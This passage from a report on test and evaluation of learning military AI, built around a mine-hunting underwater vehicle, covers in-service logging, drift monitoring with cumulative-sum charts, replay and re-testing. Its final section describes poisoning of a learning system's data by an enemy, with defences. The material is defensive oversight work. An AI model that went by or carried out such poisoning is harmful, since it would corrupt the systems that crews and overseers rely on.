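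A rough calculation can show whether fielding now or testing longer would do more harm in a particular case. Suppose a retrained classifier is expected to leave two fewer mines in the water each week than the present one. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and would instead leave five more each week, and crews would take eight weeks to notice. Four more weeks of testing would reveal the fault.

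- **Waiting** costs the benefit of a good classifier for four weeks, or 0.8 × 4 × 2 = 6.4 mines on average.
- **Fielding now** risks eight weeks with a bad one, or 0.2 × 8 × 5 = 8 mines on average.

Waiting is slightly better here. If crews could notice the fault in four weeks, fielding now would be better, because it would miss only 4 mines on average. The amount of testing needed before fielding therefore depends partly on how quickly users can detect a failure afterwards, which is especially hard in mine hunting. It also depends on the situation, since delay does very little harm in peacetime, when nobody is laying mines. The 20% is usually a guess, so officials should check whether a different value would change the decision.

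Requiring the same evidence for every kind of AI would be wasteful. Josh Wallin of CNAS said at his report's launch that he worries process will slow the Pentagon down if it treats all AI alike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He argued that a system for personnel work needs very different tests from a weapon.

CNAS makes a similar argument about test safety. Losing an uncrewed vehicle in a trial may be expensive, but the risk to human life differs from that in a crewed aircraft or submarine, so the Pentagon could write different safety rules for such trials. A navy might send its underwater vehicle close to rocks in a strong current, where no test director would send a crew, and learn sooner where it fails. Divers and passing ships would still need protection, and a satellite that breaks up can endanger other spacecraft.

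The mine-hunting vehicle's lack of a crew is a good argument for bolder trials, but it does not justify accepting weaker evidence before fielding, because crewed ships will follow the vehicle through the channel.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Testers report what the evidence supports. A commander or official then decides whether to use the system, weighing the need for it, the alternatives, the cost and the time available. Richard and colleagues note that the person with this authority is usually outside the test organisation. Tate and colleagues treat a licence as permission based on enough assurance for the purpose, not as proof that the system is dependable.

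Suppose a port needs fuel within two days, and the only open route crosses rock. The testers found that the narrow claim does not cover rock, where an earlier release detected only 36 of 50 dummies. They can add that, at the same rate, the vehicle would miss about three mines in ten. The commander may still send it, because the alternative is to let tankers through with no search. That can be a sound decision, and the testers don't need to change their finding to support it. If they described the vehicle as reliable over rock, the next crew might rely on it even when they had a safer choice.

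A written record should separate the testers' findings from the commander's decision. The testers state which version they tested, the conditions, the results and the gaps in the evidence. The commander states which gaps to accept, for which mission, until when and with what precautions, such as sending the least valuable ship first.

This separation is harder to keep when testing moves closer to the fighting. Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, suggested that units might need their own qualified AI testers in wartime, since updates may arrive within hours or days. Such a tester would know the local conditions well, but would also report to the commander who wants the system. A second opinion from a test agency, even by radio after the mission, would help show whether pressure had affected the tester's finding.

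An official has to decide more than once whether to field a system that changes in service. If the claim for the underwater vehicle expires on 31 May and nobody has run new trials, continuing to use the vehicle means accepting a risk that the old results no longer measure.

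## Monitoring the fielded system and testing it again

If the navy keeps using its underwater vehicle after the trials, the crew's records become the main evidence of whether the trial results still hold. The vehicle's success rate will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. It may also rise because the vehicle has adapted usefully, or fall because of harmful drift, in which learning or a change in the surroundings makes the vehicle worse at its task. Testers need records that let them distinguish between chance, useful adaptation and harmful drift.

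### What to record in service

For each contact, the vehicle should store the sonar image, the label and score it gave, what it did next, the conditions at the time, and the classifier, alarm threshold and contact map in use. When a diver checks the contact, the crew should add what the object actually was, and the date and method of the check. The crew should also record each time it overrules the vehicle.

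Small faults in a recording system can remove the evidence that testers most need. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. When the software could not read an agent's decision, it entered a default answer, and the log did not show which answers were defaults. The software also rewrote the logs of the cases that most needed explaining, those in which the decision varied between runs, and left out what the agents' tools had returned. An underwater vehicle would have a similar fault if it logged a contact as harmless whenever its classifier failed to finish in time.

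The record also needs some information about missed mines, which the navy can get by hiding dummy mines or by sending a second vehicle over a few randomly chosen strips of seabed.

### Inputs, behaviour and outcomes

Input monitoring compares recent sensor data with the data from the trials. For the underwater vehicle, it might track seabed texture, background noise and the number of echoes per image. It needs no ground truth, so it can detect within hours that the vehicle has left its operating envelope.

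Monitoring for drift can raise many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several common detectors daily for 30 days on data that had not changed, and several raised alarms on more than one day. With fewer than 200 samples a day, the population stability index, a widely used measure, raised an alarm nearly every day. Another detector rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost all real changes. Even a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily checks.

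More seriously, input monitoring cannot detect a change inside the system. Abbass and colleagues point out that a system with hidden internal states can give different outputs for the same inputs. For example, a contact map can make the vehicle skip an oil drum without changing the sonar images.

Behaviour monitoring tracks what the system does, such as the share of contacts it flags or how often it makes a second pass. Testers can also run recent sonar recordings through a frozen copy of the approved version, a check that *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests for agents. If the vehicle and the copy label 2% of contacts differently in the first week and 9% in the sixth, the vehicle has changed internally, whether or not the water has changed too. The comparison does not show which version is right, but if there are 500 contacts, divers need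 to check only the 45 labelled differently to find out which version labels more contacts correctly.

Outcome monitoring scores results against ground truth. It is the slowest of the three kinds of monitoring and the only one that can show whether a change helped. The table shows how the three work together.

| Inputs | Vehicle and frozen copy | Outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trials | Agree | Within the usual range | Ordinary variation |
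| Changed | Disagree | Vehicle does better than the copy | Useful adaptation |
| Changed or not | Disagree | Vehicle does worse than the copy | Harmful learning |
| Changed | Agree | Both do worse than in the trials | Surroundings that neither version can handle |

Testers have to measure ordinary variation before the system enters service so that they can recognise it later. They do this by repeating the same task from the same starting state. Results can vary widely for AI agents. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. They removed the deliberate randomness from the models' answers wherever the settings allowed it, but the agents still often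 succeeded on one run and failed on the next. A tester who tried each task once before an update and once after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

A frozen sonar classifier's results should vary much less when it processes the same recording repeatedly. They will still vary at sea, because two passes over the same mine produce different images.

### A cumulative-sum chart

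A simple rule, such as an alarm after two failures in one week, wastes evidence because it starts over each week. A cumulative-sum chart carries the evidence forward. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and uses a version of it to detect drift in image classification. Hospitals use the charts to monitor surgery. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgical results over a period can delay detecting a decline, and recommend updating a cumulative sum after every case.

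Suppose the vehicle succeeds on 95% of its scored contacts when it enters service, and the navy wants an alarm if the rate falls to 85%. The score for each outcome is the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is at the lower rate:

failure: ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05) = +1.10

success: ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95) = −0.11

The crew adds each score to a running total and raises the alarm when the total reaches 4. If the total would fall below zero, the crew sets it to zero so that a long run of successes can't hide a later decline. One failure raises the total from 0 to 1.10, and ten successes in a row bring it back to zero. Four failures trigger the alarm if no more than three successes in total come between the first failure and the last.

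At a success rate of 95%, the average score is −0.05, so the total usually stays near zero. At 85%, the average is 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about +0.07. Dividing 4 by 0.07 gives a wait of roughly 57 scored outcomes after the decline, or about 11 weeks at five outcomes a week. This estimate is slightly too long because it ignores the floor at zero. An exact calculation gives an average of about 49 outcomes, or ten weeks. By then the vehicle has failed about seven times, compared with the two or three expected at its old rate.

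A lower alarm level detects the decline sooner but causes more false alarms. These are exact averages for one vehicle, starting from a total of zero:

| Alarm level | Outcomes until a false alarm, with no decline | Outcomes until detection, after a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 (7 months) | 22 (4 weeks) |
| 3 | 520 (2 years) | 36 (7 weeks) |
| 4 | 1,500 (6 years) | 49 (10 weeks) |

An alarm level of 2 may suit a single vehicle, since a false alarm every seven months does little harm compared with six more weeks of missed mines. With 20 vehicles, each with its own chart, the same level would produce a false alarm about every ten days, and crews might start to ignore them. *KAISEN* (2026) measured the same trade-off in 48 test runs of medical risk models, each with a deliberate shift in the data. Doubling the alarm level cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but also reduced the shifts detected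 from 41 to 38.

This chart is poor at detecting smaller declines. If the success rate falls only to 92%, the average score is still negative, so the total doesn't trend steadily upward and an alarm may take years. A navy that wants to detect such a decline needs a second chart designed for it, which will require many more outcomes.

The chart also depends on an accurate baseline. A rate of 95% estimated from 60 outcomes has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the true rate was 93% all along, false alarms at level 4 will come about every 390 outcomes instead of every 1,500.

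If ten vehicles carry the same frozen release, the navy can combine their results on one chart and detect a decline in the release's performance in about a week. It should not combine results from vehicles that learn separately, because the chart would probably not show a decline in just one of them. If one of the ten falls to 85%, the fleet's rate falls only to 94%.

Moving a vehicle to harder waters can make the vehicle itself seem to have got worse. Surgeons have the same problem when they treat sicker patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a chart in which the amount each outcome adds or subtracts depends on the patient's predicted risk. In its data, that risk rises from about 2.5% for a patient with a score of 0 on a standard scale to about 20% for a patient with a score of 30. Suppose the vehicle's expected failure rates are 4% over sand and 28%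 over rock, and the navy wants to detect a tripling of the odds of failure. A failure then adds 1.02 over sand but only 0.65 over rock, while a success subtracts 0.08 over sand and 0.44 over rock. The crew should also keep the unadjusted chart, because a commander needs to know that the vehicle is missing more mines even when the rocky seabed is the cause.

A second total can track improvement, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains for surgery. For a learning vehicle, this total can be evidence that an adaptation helped. It can also reveal faulty scoring, since a sudden rise to 100% may only mean that the vehicle has memorised where the dummies are.

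### When ground truth arrives late

The ten-week wait assumes that the crew learns each result at once. If divers need six weeks to check a contact, the alarm comes about 16 weeks after the decline. If the vehicle also updates its classifier every week, the newest score applies to a version six updates old. A limit on how far the vehicle may adapt should therefore account for how long results take to arrive. A simple rule would allow no more change in six weeks than the trials covered.

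Satellite operators may wait just as long to learn whether their software was right. If the software reports a ship in a photograph, the operator can score the report when another sensor or the ship's radio broadcast confirms it, which may take days or never happen. Confirmation is also more likely near busy ports and in clear weather, which probably make the task easier, so the average score may be too high.

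Operators can get quicker results by testing the system on known objects. A satellite can photograph an airfield whose layout the operator already knows, or an underwater vehicle can pass a hidden dummy. Success with the airfield shows that the camera points correctly and the software still works, but it is little evidence that the system can detect small or camouflaged targets.

A navy can also estimate the error without ground truth. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) applies a cumulative sum to such an estimate for models that run in mobile phone networks. The method missed some of its false-alarm targets after a short calibration period, which provided too little data to establish how much the estimate normally varied. A navy can use this kind of monitoring to decide which contacts to check first, but not to replace the checks.

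### Finding the cause

After an alarm, testers should first check the scoring. A navigation error or a dummy that has moved can make a correct detection look like a miss. If the scoring is correct, they can look for the cause by repeating runs from a saved state, replaying recorded inputs and changing the stored memory.

To repeat a run, testers load a saved copy of the vehicle's parameters and memory and give it the same task several times. Large differences between the runs suggest that the original failure may have happened by chance. Testers should compare the steps in each run as well as the final decision. In Khatchadourian's results, one AI agent reached the same decision in every run on 84% of its cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended with a suspicious record in quarantine, but only one included a call to the tool for alerting a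 person. In other cases, the runs used the same sequence of tools but ended in different decisions.

The more times a system is run, the less likely it is to give the same answer every time, so testers who compare two versions must run both the same number of times. A system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give it in three out of three runs 73% of the time, but in eight out of eight only 43% of the time.

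Replay feeds recorded inputs back into the system. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists four conditions for a faithful replay, which for the underwater vehicle would mean the following:

1. The task, starting state, software and settings are the same as in the original run.
2. The software always does the same thing when its state and inputs are the same.
3. The recording includes every outside input that affected the vehicle, in the right order.
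4. The replay program checks that each recorded input matches the point the run has reached before supplying it.

Software agents can meet such conditions. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, recorded everything that passed between agents and outside services, then replayed the runs without a network connection. All 250 replays across five kinds of work reproduced the original. This is good evidence that the recordings were complete. It does not show that the language model would give the same answers again, because the replay program supplied the model's recorded answers too.

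Testers can also change one recorded input to see whether it caused the failure, or test a repair against the same fault. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, did both with 120 invented scenarios in which one of an agent's tools failed, for example by returning an error or outdated data. Repeating 36 of the scenarios gave identical results, so random variation was unlikely to explain a success after a repair. Making the weakest agent retry when a tool didn't respond raised its success from 3 in 10 scenarios to 10 in 10. No repair helped much with outdated data, and the agent still passed only 3 or 4 in 10 of those scenarios. An old contact map could cause the same kind of error in an underwater vehicle, because it looks valid and produces no error message.

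A repair that changes the vehicle's route still needs a simulator or a new trial, because a recording covers only the original route.

A memory test varies only the stored memory. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on professional tasks with no memories, with neutral memories, or with memories of a user's irrelevant habits. In one scenario, memories of how quickly the user skimmed novels could lead the model to choose a quick check instead of a thorough one before a large change to a product catalogue. With the irrelevant habits in memory, the models changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Testers need the neutral memories as a control to tell whether the content of the memories or merely their presence caused the effect.

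Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible, so these rates do not predict how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. When they paired each task with memories written for a different task, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another.

Testers can use the same method to find out whether the underwater vehicle's classifier or its contact map caused a decline. In this invented example, they replay one sonar recording with different combinations of the classifier and map versions saved in March and June, and count how many of 100 dummies each combination flags.

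| | March map | June map |
|---|---|---|
| March classifier | 92 | 84 |
| June classifier | 91 | 83 |

The June map accounts for almost all of the decline, so retraining the classifier would not help. The crew should find and delete the faulty entries. Testers should also try an unrelated map of the same size, in case the decline occurs because the software runs out of time on large maps.

### Testing the system again

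A navy could use the following procedure for the mine-hunting vehicle. The approved assurance case should set the limits in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them after a bad result.

**1. Triggers for a re-test.** The events that trigger a re-test should include a new release, a hardware change, an alarm on the cumulative-sum chart, too much disagreement with the frozen copy, a move outside the operating envelope, a new type of mine, a serious incident and the expiry of the evidence. The crew should stop relying on the affected function, or add a second check, until testers have found the cause.

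**2. Match the scope to the change.** A change rarely invalidates all of the old evidence.

| Change | Old results that still count | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold moves within its approved range | All, if the trials covered both ends of the range | None, but testers review the log |
| Engineers retrain the classifier | Hull, navigation and collision-avoidance trials | Recorded images, every past failure and a short sea trial |
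| Engineers fit a new sonar | Hull pressure tests | Everything that uses the sonar, including the safety monitor |
| Vehicle moves to a new kind of seabed | Results for the old seabed | A trial on the new seabed |
| Enemy lays a new type of mine | Results for the old types | A trial with dummies of the new type |

If the vehicle learns on the new seabed, testers also have to repeat the old tests, because it may forget what it knew.

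**3. Run the regression test on both versions.** Testers should give the old and new versions the same images and count the ones on which they differ. Suppose the old version labels 475 of 500 images correctly and the new one 470. If the new version lost 25 images that the old one had labeled correctly and gained 20 others, chance alone would produce a loss at least that large more than one time in four. If it lost five and gained none, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce such a loss only about one time in 32. Testers should also look at the lost images, because losing five images of the same type of mine is more serious than losing five unrelated ones. They should add images to the set as the navy learns about new conditions, which Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists as an option for independent test data.

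**4. Deciding whether to keep, restrict or replace the version in service.** Restoring an earlier version is quick, but that version has to work in present conditions. If engineers retrained the classifier to recognise a new mine, restoring the earlier version would make the vehicle miss that mine again. The crew must also restore a matching contact map, and should practise the procedure before they need it.

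**5. Set a new baseline.** The crew resets the running total to zero and estimates the new version's success rate from its own trials. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how hospitals can use the same kind of chart to judge whether a new surgical team or a reorganisation has made care better or worse. The navy should keep a second chart with the original requirement as its baseline. Otherwise the success rate could fall from 95% to 93%, 91% and 89% over three releases while each release still met its own baseline.

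**6. Set new expiry dates.** Each test result should expire when something it depends on changes, or on a fixed date if such a change could go unnoticed. A pressure test of the hull might stay valid for years, while a detection rate measured in winter might stay valid only until the surface water warms. Results from a classifier that learns at sea should expire soonest, because the classifier may have changed within a week of the test.

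### Changes approved in advance

Repeating the whole approval process for every release would be slow. To avoid this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets the manufacturer of a device that uses AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

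A similar plan for the underwater vehicle might allow engineers to retrain the classifier on new sonar images of five listed mine types over sand. Each release would have to detect the mines in at least 475 of 500 sealed images, lose no more than two percentage points in its detection rate for any mine type, and pass a short sea trial. A new sonar, a sixth mine type or a wider range for the alarm threshold would need separate approval. The plan would save the approving official's time without reducing the testing. The developer and the navy would also have to agree on pass marks before either had seen the results.

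Other features of the medical system would be harder to transfer. A device that detects tumours keeps the same purpose for years, and tumours do not change to deceive it, whereas a navy's missions and enemies change. A hospital that confirms 200 results a week would also collect the 49 outcomes in the cumulative-sum example in less than two days, whereas the vehicle's crew needs ten weeks. A military plan should therefore allow smaller changes than a medical one, or require more testing before each release.

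The FDA is also independent of the companies that make the devices and the hospitals that use them. In a defence ministry, the office that wants the update and the office that approves it may answer to the same minister, so an independent test agency should at least hold the sealed images and have the power to suspend the plan. The plan suits retraining better than online learning, because retraining produces a fixed version to test before each release. For online learning, the official can approve the update rule and its bounds in advance, but the resulting versions still need monitoring.

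### Deliberate corruption of learning data

An enemy who knows a system learns from its surroundings may try to teach it something false, for example with harmless objects shaped like mines, as described earlier. Someone with access to the training data could also insert false examples or labels, and an agent that keeps notes could store misleading information from a trusted source. The system may then work normally until it meets the situation the enemy planned for.

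Monitoring alone is a weak defence because it detects a problem only after harm has begun. With the chart described above, a vehicle could miss mines for ten weeks before the alarm. Testers should therefore check an update before it takes effect. New data should be kept separate until someone has checked where they came from and whether they conflict with older data. Engineers can then train a candidate version and compare it with the current one on sealed images from another source, so that the enemy could not have influenced them. If the candidate passes, the navy can try it on one vehicle before releasing it to the fleet.

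A vehicle that learns during a mission can't wait for people to do all this, so it has to rely on the test images it carries and the bounds on learning described earlier.

A general test may not detect a narrow change. If corruption affects one image in 500, a random set of 500 images has a 37% chance of containing no affected images. Testers should add images of the objects an enemy would most want the vehicle to miss. The navy should also record which data went into each version. If it later finds that one source was corrupt, engineers can remove its data, retrain from the last clean version and list every search that used an affected version, so that crews know which channels to search again.
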